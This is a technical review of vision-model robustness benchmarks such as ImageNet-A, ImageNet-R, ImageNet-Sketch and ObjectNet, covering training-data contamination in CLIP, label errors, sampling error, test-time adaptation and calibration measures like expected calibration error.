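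The evidence on domain contamination is much stronger for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Copies and renditions explain almost none of CLIP's accuracy on the latter two, but researchers don't know how much that accuracy depends on similar photographs in the training data.

### Mixing photographs and renditions

A model trained only on photographs can still recognise some drawings. The LAION-Natural model scored 17.8% on the cleaned versions of the seven rendition sets, where random guessing would average about 0.3%. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions the classifier missed. If 2% of LAION-Natural is mislabelled, that is more than a million images, and some of them will be drawings.

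To see how the two kinds of image work together, Mayilvahanan and colleagues first kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the proportions. They plotted each model's average accuracy on natural sets against its average accuracy on rendition sets and took the point furthest from the origin as the best. If n and r are the two averages, this means the highest value of

√(n² + r²)

On the cleaned scores in the table, that value is 43.5 for LAION-Natural, 56.4 with 13 million renditions and 57.1 with 16 million. Across all the sizes tested, the best mixtures were 25% to 50% renditions and the rest natural images.

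LAION-Rendition has only 16 million images, so an equal mixture can't exceed about 32 million, and a mixture of one rendition to three photographs can't exceed about 63 million. The best range could be different for a dataset of billions of images. It also depends on giving the two kinds of test equal weight, and someone who only wanted to classify photographs would choose fewer renditions.

LAION's mixture may already be close to the best range. It has about one rendition for every two natural images according to the hand labels, which is within that range, and one for every four according to the default classifiers, which is just outside it. The training results support the hand labels. Of the mixtures the researchers built, the one with 13 million renditions, or 23%, came closest to the effective robustness of models trained on LAION-200M. Ambiguous images with some drawn elements probably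 help too, but they did not study the effect of these images separately.

A second experiment kept the number of photographs fixed and added increasing numbers of renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition sets. Training on photographs therefore helps a model recognize renditions, although a small number of renditions raised accuracy more than a much larger number of extra photographs. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, with quickly diminishing returns.

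### Adding one style at a time

LAION-Natural lacks every kind of drawing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on paintings and clip art could recognize sketches without training on them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by adding images in other styles to a collection of photographs. Their main experiments used Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet photographs, images from DomainNet, and a ResNet-50 image network. They divided DomainNet's classes into two groups and tested every model on sketches from the second group.

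| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles | 30.1 |
| Sketches of the first group | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of the first group | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of both groups | 44.3 |

The last row shows the best a model could do if it had seen sketches of the objects in the test. A model that had seen those objects as clip art, paintings and so on, but had seen no sketches, covered about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Adding sketches of unrelated objects raised this to about 70%, even though the model had still never seen sketches of the test objects.

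Sketches of the first group did not help, and they lowered accuracy by two points when the model had also seen other styles. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model tended to answer with an object from the first group for any sketch, because all the sketches in its training data showed those objects. To check, they replaced those sketches with drawings from ImageNet-Sketch of objects that weren't among the possible answers, and accuracy rose by eight or nine points.

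Some styles are too unusual for this to work. When the model had seen doodles of the first group of classes and every other style, it correctly labelled 50.7% of doodles of the first group but only 1.7% of doodles of the second. Removing all mention of the style from the captions didn't help. The researchers compared the neurons that mattered most for each class and found that the network shared fewer of them between doodles and other styles than among the other styles.

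These results help reconcile the two LAION experiments. The pruned LAION collection still contained millions of drawings, mostly of things other than the test images, much like the row with 36.9% accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP lost so little accuracy, though they say other causes are possible. LAION-Natural is more like the first row.

The experiments were small, with base collections of about 0.5 to 10 million images. The pattern was the same across three base collections, three image networks and the SigLIP loss.

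### Unlearning, and how well a model has learned its data

Retraining is expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget DomainNet. A small classifier learned to tell the image network's embeddings of DomainNet pictures from random noise, while the image network learned to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, the model trained on 595,000 ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its other abilities. A second model trained on the same pictures without unlearning.

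| Test set | Without unlearning | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet validation | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0 | 18.2 |

Son and colleagues treat the unlearned model as an approximation of one that has never seen these styles, but the ImageNet-Sketch result suggests that the approximation is poor. Accuracy fell by almost 12 points on DomainNet's sketches, by less than one on ImageNet-Sketch, and by three on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The model seems to have forgotten something specific to DomainNet's pictures rather than how to recognise sketches.

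They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets. Accuracy was lower on datasets that differed more from ImageNet (correlation −0.76), which they describe as consistent with domain contamination. This is weak evidence for contamination, though, because their score measures distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's training data. The part of the score based on images alone had a correlation of only −0.10, against −0.61 for the part based on class names, so unfamiliar classes seem to have mattered more than unfamiliar styles.

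Teterwak and colleagues tested CLIP models fine-tuned with recent domain generalisation methods and found that a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. The similarity between the image's embedding and that of its correct label before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. Accuracy was almost zero for images with low similarity to their label and nearly perfect for those with high similarity. Similar pictures in the training data evidently do not guarantee that the model has learned to connect them with the right words.

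That second result partly follows from how CLIP classifies images. It picks the label whose embedding is closest to the image's, so an image close to its correct label is usually one the model could already classify. The more informative finding is that fine-tuning changed so little. When Teterwak and colleagues split five standard test collections by how close each image was to its correct label, every method did poorly on the images that the pretrained model had not already matched with their labels, and recent methods did no better on them than older ones.

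### From 57 million images to billions

All the LAION-Natural models use a ViT-B/32 trained on at most 57 million images. PE-core G, which scores 96.5% on ImageNet-R, has a far larger image network and learned from about 95 times as many image-text pairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger scale because the ratio of about 0.4 stayed the same from 16 to 57 million images, and because earlier studies found that effective robustness depends on the kind of training data, not its amount.

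The second, stronger reason is that the ratio probably can't stay at 0.4, because models trained on all kinds of pictures already score near the maximum on ImageNet-R, while a photograph-only model would still have room to improve. The rough ImageNet-R trend line calculated earlier from two ResNets predicts about 80% accuracy on renditions for a model that correctly labels 98% of photographs in the matching 200 classes. A line through two points is a weak guide that far out, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. A model trained on billions of photographs could have no effective robustness and still recognise most renditions.

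LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition may also differ in which objects they show, because the researchers did not control for this and people draw some things more than they photograph them. Removing the renditions may therefore have removed most of the pictures of certain objects. This probably isn't the main cause, since accuracy on the natural sets did not fall, but it could explain some of the difference on the rendition sets. Kempf and colleagues kept the distribution of classes constant and still found a large effect of style. They suggest a larger version of their experiment based on LAION-Natural, but say they lack the computing power to run it.

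### Does coverage count as robustness?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", where OOD means out-of-domain. In a 2024 workshop version, they wrote that large-scale data "merely obscures" the problem. The project's website repeats the illusion claim, but a one-line summary above it is milder, stating that renditions in the training data significantly influence CLIP's performance on changes of style. Their experiment clearly supports the mildest of these statements, but whether it supports the strongest depends on how one defines robustness.

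ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch do not measure the robustness of a model trained on LAION, if robustness means coping with kinds of pictures that were absent from training. When the researchers removed nearly all renditions from the training data, most of CLIP's advantage disappeared. Shi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion without retraining on filtered data, by using a test set drawn from LAION as a second reference.

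If robustness means working well on the varied pictures that people have, the word "illusion" is too strong. CLIP recognises drawings it has never seen, and copies in its training data explain very little of that ability. Collecting many kinds of training picture is also the most effective known way to achieve this robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues want models to match the human ability to interpret abstract drawings, but the comparison is imperfect because nearly everyone has grown up with picture books and cartoons.

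Training on a range of styles can also improve accuracy on styles missing from the training data. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on several other styles but no sketches was about 1.5 times as accurate on sketches as one trained on photographs. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports a similar result for combinations of objects that never occur together in the pretraining data. This is evidence that models can recognise kinds of picture they have not seen in training, although the gains were partial and can disappear, as they did with the doodles.

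For someone choosing a model, the importance of this disagreement depends on the images the model will have to handle. A score of 96.5% on ImageNet-R is good evidence that a model can classify cartoons, toys and origami like those on the web, but poor evidence that it can classify images from, say, a new kind of sensor, because the score may come from familiarity with the styles in the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, raise the same doubt about artificial image distortions and build a test from distortions meant to be rare on the web.

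The same problem has come up in forecasting. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) describes tests of pretrained time-series forecasting models. All the test data were newer than the models, so the training data could not have included copies of them. Even so, the largest advantage over other methods was in the subject area that made up most of one model's training data, and only that model's family had it. The paper argues that a test of generalisation has to hold out whole subject areas and not just recent dates, which is possible only if developers disclose what their training data contain. The developers of BASIC and the original CLIP have kept their training images private.

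## Whether the test sets can still tell models apart

A test set helps researchers compare models only as long as better models get clearly better scores on it. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when this stops, but the word covers three different conditions:

- Ceiling: the best score is close to the highest that the test's labels allow.
- Progress: the best score has barely risen for years.
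- Separation: the differences between the models under comparison are no larger than the errors in measuring them.

For the largest models, ImageNet-R scores are close to their ceiling, have stopped rising, and hardly differ between the best models. ImageNet-Sketch scores have also stopped rising, but at about 77%, far below their ceiling. ImageNet-A scores are close to their ceiling but still separate the best models. ObjectNet scores could still rise, but they hardly separate the best models. Smaller models still get quite different scores on all four test sets.

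### Scores from 2022 to 2025

The table compares CoCa, from May 2022, with the two strongest image-text models of early 2025. The last column shows how PE-core G's error rate differs from CoCa's.

| Test set | CoCa (2022) | SigLIP 2 g (2025) | PE-core G (2025) | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 86.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 | +7% |
| ImageNet-R | 96.5 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 77.6 | 77.4 | 76.5 | +5% |
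| ImageNet-A | 90.2 | 90.5 | 92.6 | −24% |
| ObjectNet | 82.7 | 88.0 | 88.2 | −32% |

The largest gain was on ObjectNet, but most of it came by February 2023, when LiT-22B reached 87.6%. The best score rose by only 0.6 points in the following two years.

Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have both stalled, at very different levels. ImageNet-Sketch scores seem to move with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, staying 7.6 to 8.9 points below it for all three models. ImageNet-Sketch uses the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, but its black-and-white drawings leave out the coat colours that help distinguish some dog breeds. CoCa's training data may also have helped it on both tests. Bolya and colleagues suspect that JFT-3B, the private Google collection used to train several of the older models, is tuned for ImageNet.

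Smaller models have made a good deal of progress that doesn't show up in the best scores. SigLIP L, from 2023, and SigLIP 2 L, from 2025, have image networks of the same size and take images of the same width. SigLIP 2 L is more accurate by 0.7 points on ImageNet-R, 1.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.5 on ObjectNet and 7.8 on ImageNet-A.

### Human accuracy

Papers sometimes give 90% as the human accuracy on ImageNet-A, which would put PE-core G above people. The figure comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues "estimate" that their own graduate students score about 90%. Graduate students also picked the pictures, so other people would probably do worse. In 2026, Jia and colleagues present "≈ 90% human accuracy" as a fact rather than an estimate.

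The human scores that Li and colleagues measured, 79.5% and 76.7%, are for ImageNet-A-Plus, their cropped and refiltered version. The two volunteers saw the same 600 pictures. Both were right on 384 and both were wrong on 47. On the other 169, only one of them was right. Cohen's kappa measures whether two people's errors overlap more than chance would predict:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For the two volunteers these are 71.8% and 65.7%, so κ is about 0.18, where 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same pictures. Most of their errors were therefore individual slips or gaps in knowledge, and few came from pictures that nobody could recognise. For 92% of the pictures, at least one volunteer was right, so a single person's score is too low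 to use as the ceiling on accuracy.

The 95% human accuracy on ObjectNet is also not directly comparable with classifier accuracy. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) explains that Barbu and colleagues asked people to mention the objects in the scene. Someone who mentions several objects has more chances to be right than a classifier, which has one. The paper still recommends measuring human performance on ObjectNet as a baseline.

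The best human data on sketches come from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). People saw pictures from 17 test sets, including some from ImageNet-Sketch, for a fifth of a second each and chose among 16 broad categories such as chair, dog and airplane. Sketches were one of five kinds of image on which people were still more accurate than the models of the time. But telling a dog from a chair is far easier than telling apart 120 breeds of dog, so this result doesn't show how far above 77% a person would score on the full test. There seems to be no published human score for ImageNet-R.

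### How wrong labels limit ImageNet scores

Label errors limit scores more directly, because a model that names the object correctly still loses a point if the label is wrong. ImageNet's own validation set shows how large this effect can be. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs. Seven trained annotators worked through the classes in related groups, such as birds or terriers, and wrote a definition of each class before labelling its pictures. They then drew a box around every object that stood out at first glance, and could consult suggestions from several models.

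They found objects of more than one class in 33.3% of the photographs and no object from any ImageNet class in 3.8%. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. One picture labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

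A perfect classifier, one that always names an object in the picture and chooses at random if there are several, would score only about 73% against the original labels. It would match the label on the 28,685 photographs that have one object and a correct label, and on perhaps half of the 15,279 that have several objects and a correct label.

Real models score much higher, partly because they learn the habits of the people who labelled ImageNet. The clearest case is EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. It matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 photographs that show at least one ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues' breakdown implies that at most 42,570 of these matches were on correctly labelled photographs, so EVA-02 must have repeated at least 1,370 of the 4,150 wrong labels in this group, or a third. It probably learned to make these errors from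 the training set, which ImageNet's makers labelled in much the same way.

### How corrected labels reorder models

The next table shows accuracy on the same 48,114 photographs under the original and the corrected labels. Scoring with the corrected labels is more lenient because any valid label counts as correct, so the order of the models matters more than the rise in each score.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Rank before | Rank after |
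|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 1 | 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 2 | 2 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 87.1 | 88.2 | 3 | 5 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 4 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 5 | 7 |
| SigLIP 2 (So400M) | 85.8 | 88.4 | 6 | 4 |
| SigLIP (So400M) | 84.9 | 87.9 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 8 | 8 |

Models that had learned from ImageNet's labels gained the least. DINOv3 is one of them because the team classified each picture by a vote among the 11 most similar ImageNet training photographs, which carry their original labels. The three SigLIP models each gained two to three points and moved up the ranking. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI chat model that accepts images, gained five points.

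The same group had found larger effects in an earlier study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which covered 625 classes and tested five chat models that accept images. The weakest of them, PaliGemma 2, gained 10.8 points from the corrected labels. GPT-4o trailed EVA-02 by 13.7 points on the original labels and by 7.7 on the corrected ones. On the 1,894 photographs with a single object and a wrong original label, GPT-4o scored 38% and EVA-02 27%.

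The annotators made mistakes too. When they reviewed difficult photographs that GPT-4o had labelled differently, they accepted its answer in about half the cases, either in place of their own label or in addition to it. Volkov and colleagues later added a second round of checking, which was still under way when they published.

Both groups of annotators relabelled only ImageNet's validation photographs, so it is unknown whether corrected labels would also reorder models on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet.

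### Label errors in the four sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in each of the four sets. They ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 (g), which tend to make different mistakes, and looked at the images on which the two agreed. A label that contradicts their shared answer is suspect, although both models may be wrong. To allow for shared mistakes, the team measured how often the two models agreed on a wrong answer on ImageNet, using the corrected labels.

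On ImageNet-A the two models agreed on 3,541 pictures and contradicted the label on 14.8% of them. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, their shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time. The estimated number of wrong labels is therefore

(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433.

The ceiling in the table is the score of a model that gets every correctly labelled picture right and never repeats a wrong label.

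| Test set | Estimated wrong labels | Share of set | Ceiling | PE-core G | PE-core G's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 433 | 5.8% | 94.2 | 92.6 | 555 |
| ImageNet-R | 456 | 1.5% | 98.5 | 96.5 | 1,050 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2,861 | 5.6% | 94.4 | 76.5 | 11,960 |
| ObjectNet | 436 | 2.3% | 97.7 | 88.2 | 2,190 |

If these estimates are right, up to three quarters of PE-core G's remaining errors on ImageNet-A come from wrong labels. On ImageNet-Sketch the share is at most about a quarter, so wrong labels can't explain why scores there have stalled.

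Volkov and colleagues call their counts lower bounds, since the two models won't agree on every mislabelled picture. But the method assumes that the models share mistakes as often on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which was filtered for hard pictures. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer on only 47% of it, compared with 75% of ImageNet-R. If the models share mistakes more often on hard pictures than the method assumes, the estimate would be too high.

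An independent count for ImageNet-A is lower. The volunteers who cropped its pictures for Li and colleagues discarded 127 of them, or 1.7%. They knew each label and were only looking for the object, so they could easily have missed an animal labelled as the wrong species. Together the two counts suggest an accuracy ceiling of 94% to 98%.

Overlapping class names are a minor problem for ImageNet-A because its makers chose the classes to avoid them. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) finds that errors between overlapping classes are rare on ImageNet-A, though more frequent among more accurate models.

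### Sampling error between the best models

A test set is a sample of all the pictures that its makers might have collected, so every score has some random error. If a model labels a share p of n pictures correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a 92% score on 7,500 images is about 0.3 points. In about two thirds of cases, the score lies within 0.3 points of what the model would get on a much larger set of the same kind.

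| Test set | Pictures | Standard error | PE-core G minus SigLIP 2 (g) | Difference in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.30 | +2.1 | 160 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.11 | −0.1 | 30 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 0.19 | −0.9 | 460 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0.24 | +0.2 | 40 |

Both models were tested on the same n pictures, so the uncertainty of the difference in their accuracy depends only on the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the first model gets b pictures right and only the second gets c right, the standard error of the difference is about √(b + c) / n. On ImageNet-A, b + c can't exceed the two models' combined errors, about 1,270, so the standard error is at most 0.5 points. PE-core G's lead of 2.1 points is at least four times as large.

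On ObjectNet, even if the two models share three quarters of their errors, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.2 points, as large as the difference. Under the same assumption, the standard error on ImageNet-R is 0.08 points and the difference is 0.1. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is better. The 0.9-point difference on ImageNet-Sketch is at least three standard errors, though that figure is slightly too high because some of the images are flipped or rotated copies of others.

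Other errors can be larger than the sampling error. For example, two teams' ImageNet-A results for PE-core L differ by 1.2 points, more than three times the standard error. On every set, the difference between PE-core G and SigLIP 2 in the last column is smaller than the estimated number of mislabelled pictures, so which model leads could depend on how many of the wrong labels each one matches.

Despite these nearly equal scores, the two models differ more on other tests. In Bolya and colleagues' tests on iNaturalist 2017, a collection of wildlife photographs sorted by species, PE-core G scored 41.1% and SigLIP 2 scored 31.5%. On recognising types of aircraft, PE-core G scored 78.2% and SigLIP 2 scored 73.6%.

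A test set can also distinguish models with equal scores if they get different pictures wrong. Geirhos and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare the errors of 52 models with each other and with people's. On sketches, a ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16 had a kappa of 0.74 despite their different designs. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet photographs and the other on copies repainted in the style of artworks, had a kappa of only 0.44. Most models made much the same errors on sketches whatever their design or training method. CLIP and networks trained on 940 million web images were among the few whose errors looked more like people's. This kind of comparison works better on ImageNet-Sketch, where the best models still make almost 12,000 errors each, than on ImageNet-R, where they make about 1,000, many of which may be faults in the labels.

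### Smaller models

Many applications use smaller networks, and the four sets still distinguish between them well. The three models below each have about 90 million weights in the image network and take 224-pixel images.

| Model | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 70.7 |
| SigLIP 2 B | 78.2 | 55.0 | 91.7 | 68.9 | 73.6 |
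| PE-core B | 78.4 | 62.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 | 71.9 |

The models' scores span 2.2 points on ImageNet and 17.3 on ImageNet-A, where the standard error is about 0.6. They span about three points on each of the other sets, which is still many times the standard error. PE-core B leads on ImageNet-A but comes last on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so an average over the four sets would hide differences between the models.

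ImageNet-A can also separate larger models that score similarly on ImageNet. DFN-H+, an image-text model with 0.6 billion weights in its image network, scores 84.3% on ImageNet, compared with 83.5% for PE-core L. On ImageNet-A, DFN-H+ scores 79.6% and PE-core L scores 89.0%.

ImageNet-A is too hard to separate the weakest models well. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* covers 962 models, and 801 of them score below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many of those with less than 80% on ImageNet score almost zero, so ImageNet-A is little help in ranking them. It separates models best when their scores fall between these and those of the leading web-scale models.

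### Test-time adaptation and other recent uses

Much of the current work on the four sets uses small CLIP models, whose scores leave plenty of room for improvement. One active field is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model or its answers during testing, using the test images but not their labels. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), by Huang, Chen and colleagues, evaluates more than 20 such methods on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. It covers natural shifts with ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but not ObjectNet.

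Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) is one of the best-known methods. It makes many altered copies of a test picture, such as different crops, and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts a few numbers in the text prompt to make the average prediction over these copies as definite as possible. If p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k, TPT lowers the entropy

H = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

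which is zero when one class has all the probability. ZERO skips the adjustment and lets the confident copies vote. TPS shifts the text embedding of each class instead of the prompt, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is from the pictures seen so far.

| Method | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 66.7 | 47.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
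| TPT | 68.9 | 52.1 | 76.5 | 47.9 |
| ZERO | 68.9 | 56.1 | 76.7 | 47.7 |
| TPS | 70.3 | 58.4 | 79.3 | 50.3 |
| OnZeta | 71.1 | 48.6 | 75.5 | 52.1 |

The test sets clearly separate these methods, but the best method varies from set to set. OnZeta has the highest score on ImageNet-Sketch but adds less than a point on ImageNet-A. Some differences are too small to matter. HisTPT scored 0.08 points below plain CLIP on ImageNet-A, a difference of six pictures. The choice of settings can also matter more than the choice of method. Changing the learning rate alone moved TPT's accuracy by up to 5.3 points and TPS's by up to 7.1.

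The comparison with ImageNet is less sound. The paper subtracts each method's average score on the four shifted sets from its score on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and reports a drop of 9.5 points for plain CLIP. Two of the four sets have only 200 classes, so a fair comparison would need ImageNet scores on the matching classes.

Jia and colleagues used ImageNet-A for more than classification in their audit of 22 models that combine images and text. Besides asking for class names, they had GPT-4o write questions and answers about the pictures and used a separate program to outline the objects, then tested how well models could answer the questions and find the outlines. Errors in the generated questions, answers or outlines would limit the scores on these tasks, just as wrong labels do in classification.

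## Whether the models' confidence can be trusted on the hard sets

A classifier's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to the class it picks. People often use this number to decide which answers to check. A biologist sorting wildlife photographs, for example, might accept every label with a confidence above 90% and check the rest herself. This works only if the labels she accepts are right at least nine times in ten. A model may meet that condition on ordinary photographs but not on sketches or overturned chairs.

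### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the test images into bins by confidence. For each bin b, the tester compares the share of correct answers, acc(b), with the average confidence, conf(b). With n_b images in bin b and n images in total,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here is an example with 100 pictures and three bins:

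| Bin | Pictures | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| High | 50 | 96% | 42 | 84% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 points. The model's average confidence is 77% and its accuracy is 70%, a difference of 7 points. ECE is larger because underconfidence in the low bin doesn't offset overconfidence in the other two.

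The result also depends on the number of bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) explains that errors can cancel out within wide bins, while narrow bins hold so few images that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. The paper uses 100 bins with equal numbers of images, which leaves 75 per bin on ImageNet-A. A perfectly calibrated model that got half the images in each bin right would still show an average ECE of about 4.6 points with 100 bins and about 1.8 with 15, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

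### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They also found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, works surprisingly well. It divides all of a model's class scores (logits) z by one number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

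confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence by dividing its class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The tester chooses the T that maximises the probability the model gives to the correct labels on images it was not trained on.

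A temperature fitted on ImageNet can be wrong for other images. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and its scores differ by 3 on many photographs and sketches. Without scaling, its confidence on these images is 95%. If it gets 88% of the photographs right, a temperature of 1.5 makes its confidence match its accuracy. If it gets only 60% of the sketches right, they need a temperature of 7.4, and at 1.5 its confidence on them is still 88%.

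Minderer and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were slightly overconfident on ImageNet and became more so as the test images moved further from the training data. The exception was the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which was underconfident on ImageNet. Its developers had trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. On artificially corrupted images, its calibration improved at first because its underconfidence offset the usual drift towards overconfidence. This advantage disappeared after temperature scaling on ImageNet. A low ECE on a single shifted set can thus come from two errors that cancel.

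### What filtering does to confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated model would look badly overconfident on a test set built from its own mistakes. Suppose a filter model labels 10,000 photographs. It gives 8,000 of them a confidence of 95% and gets 400 wrong, and it gives the other 2,000 a confidence of 70% and gets 600 wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the test set keeps only the 1,000 mistakes, the same model has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of zero, so its ECE is 80 points.

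ImageNet-A's selection rules made calibration worse. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image on which a filter network gave the correct class more than 15% probability, but they set no upper limit on its confidence in a wrong class. Temperature scaling can't usefully fix the filter network's calibration on the images that remain. When every answer is wrong, expected calibration error (ECE) equals average confidence. With 200 classes, the minimum is 0.5%, which the model reaches only by giving every class the same probability.

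The more a network's mistakes overlap with those of the ResNet-50 used to filter ImageNet-A, the more overconfident it looks. Calibration error on ImageNet-A, like accuracy, therefore partly measures how much a network resembles a ResNet-50.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, report calibration errors between about 30% and 65% on ImageNet-A for ImageNet-trained networks of the ResNet, ResNeXt and DPN families. They used a variant of expected calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. To test whether confidence identified the more reliable answers, they ranked the pictures by confidence, computed accuracy on the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and averaged the results. The average was below 20% for every network in the comparison, so raising the confidence threshold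 would not have helped a user much.

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet have no such filter, so overconfidence on them says more about the model.

### Models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families, including CLIP, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention. They held back a fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs to fit the temperatures. On ImageNet, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, and CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. The models ranked in much the same order on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on ImageNet, the same was generally true on the shifted sets.

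The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration, although accuracy rose with more data. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or the 300 million images of JFT had a temperature-scaled ECE on ImageNet of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points respectively. For a larger ResNet-101, the figures were 2.7, 3.1 and 2.4. The researchers suspect that architecture matters more, since the two best-calibrated families don't use convolutions. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than small ones on ImageNet but usually better calibrated on heavily corrupted images.

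They also asked how much calibration is worth to a user. In their example, the user can reject an answer at a fixed cost, for instance by sending a scan to a doctor, but accepting a wrong answer has a higher cost. They compared a large ResNet with a small one whose error rate was 8 points higher but whose ECE was 0.9 points lower. The large one had a lower total cost at every rejection rate up to 70%. Other pairs of models gave similar results on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. However, the ECE differences in these pairs were small, and differences of 10 points or more could change which model is better.

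### How a zero-shot model gets its confidence

A zero-shot model's confidence depends on the learned temperature τ, the wording of the prompt and the list of candidate classes, each of which a user can change or keep as supplied.

CLIP learns τ while matching each image with its own caption among 32,768, and nothing in this training makes its probabilities correct for the different task of labelling a picture with one of a few class names. The lighthouse cartoon described earlier, with similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.18 to its three class names, got a confidence of 88%. Dividing the scores by a further T of 1.55 lowers it to 78%.

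Every extra class on the list takes a share of the probability. If the tester adds 997 more class names, each with a similarity of 0.20 to the cartoon, the model still answers "lighthouse", but its confidence falls from 88% to 49%. With 197 extra names, it falls to 76%. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, Minderer and colleagues therefore let each model choose only among the set's 200 classes. Confidences on individual pictures are not comparable between a 200-class test and a 1,000-class test.

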